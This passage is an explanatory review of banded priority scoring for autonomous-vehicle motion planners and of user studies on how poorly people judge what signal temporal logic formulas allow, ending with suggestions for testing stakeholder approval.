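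| Stay in the lane and make little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The score is only an ordinal utility, which means it ranks outcomes but doesn't measure how much worse one is than another. Suppose a plan led to a collision in 10% of cases, with no other violation, and met every requirement in the rest. Its average score would be 3.2, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 5 for passing and returning. Halder and colleagues avoid this problem because their planner predicts a single outcome for each plan.

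The choice of bands determines which differences on a higher-priority requirement justify doing worse on a lower-priority one. The third plan in the table makes more progress than the second, so a strict order would rank it higher. But both fall in the same progress band, from 5 to 7, so the lane requirement reverses their order. Many people would agree with this reversal, since a little extra progress hardly justifies a worse lane violation.

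Other reversals are harder to defend. In a test with eight requirements and five bands for each, the banded solution violated the second requirement more than necessary and thereby satisfied the third, which the strict order would have violated. Tiny differences can also still matter at the edges of bands. Progress costs of 6.99 and 7.01 fall into different bands, so the lane has no influence on the choice between them. Approving a set of bands means approving all these cases, including those that nobody has looked at.

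Halder and colleagues tested the planner on 1,750 simulated driving scenarios with 12 requirements. Collisions and the vehicle's physical limits had one band each, and the other ten requirements had 31 each, so the score fits into 52 bits. They compared the planner with the usual sequential method, which minimises violation of the most important requirement, fixes the result as a constraint, then moves to the next. The sequential method found no feasible plan in 51.3% of the scenarios. In the others, both methods produced plans of almost the same quality, but the sequential method took 4.9 seconds on average and the new planner took 0.38.

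Both methods used the same solver, which tries random variations of a trajectory. In the sequential method, the solver discarded every variation that broke an earlier constraint, so a solver better suited to constraints might have failed less often. Even 0.38 seconds is longer than the 0.2 seconds between the steps of a plan, so a real car would need faster hardware or would have to replan less often. Halder and colleagues also want a safety operator or an automatic check to approve each planned violation before the car carries it out. If the operator or check refuses, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

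### How well people judge what a formula allows

Weights, priorities, bands and the STL formulas themselves all depend on human judgement. Researchers often argue that stakeholders can check STL formulas because every symbol has a clear meaning. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 game positions in which a robot had to fetch a flag and avoid opponents, each with an STL formula for the robot's movements. They had to say whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

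Participants answered correctly 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%. Writing the formula out in English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English version. Those familiar with formal methods did slightly better, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

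The errors were also more common where they were more dangerous. Participants usually recognised formulas that guaranteed a win, but when a formula allowed the robot to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop looking once they have found one winning plan. A stakeholder who approves a formula in this way hasn't checked whether it also allows bad behaviour.

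Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's accuracy by making them work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten formulas as valid or invalid. One group just answered. A second had to draw three winning paths that satisfied the formula before calling it valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. A third did the same while a program checked that each path satisfied the formula. Overall accuracy was 65% (standard deviation 15 points), and the groups did not differ significantly. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so a figure higher than the earlier study's doesn't show that people did better.

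Halder and colleagues respond to these studies by noting that, in practice, experts write the formulas or algorithms derive them from data. Someone still has to check that a formula expresses what the stakeholders want, and the trained participants' overconfidence suggests that experts' formulas need checking too. Neither study included weights or bands, which are probably harder to judge because their effects depend on units and on which other requirements fail at the same time.

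A stakeholder's signature under a formula and a list of weights is therefore weak evidence that they agree with the resulting behaviour. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs next to the formula and asking people which of several formulas is valid, to counter the tendency to say yes. For conflicts, a team could show stakeholders plans like the five in the table and ask them to rank the plans before they see the planner's order. The most informative pairs would be those on either side of a band boundary and those whose order the bands reverse. The team could also add a few formulas known to permit a collision, without telling the reviewers, and count how many they approve.
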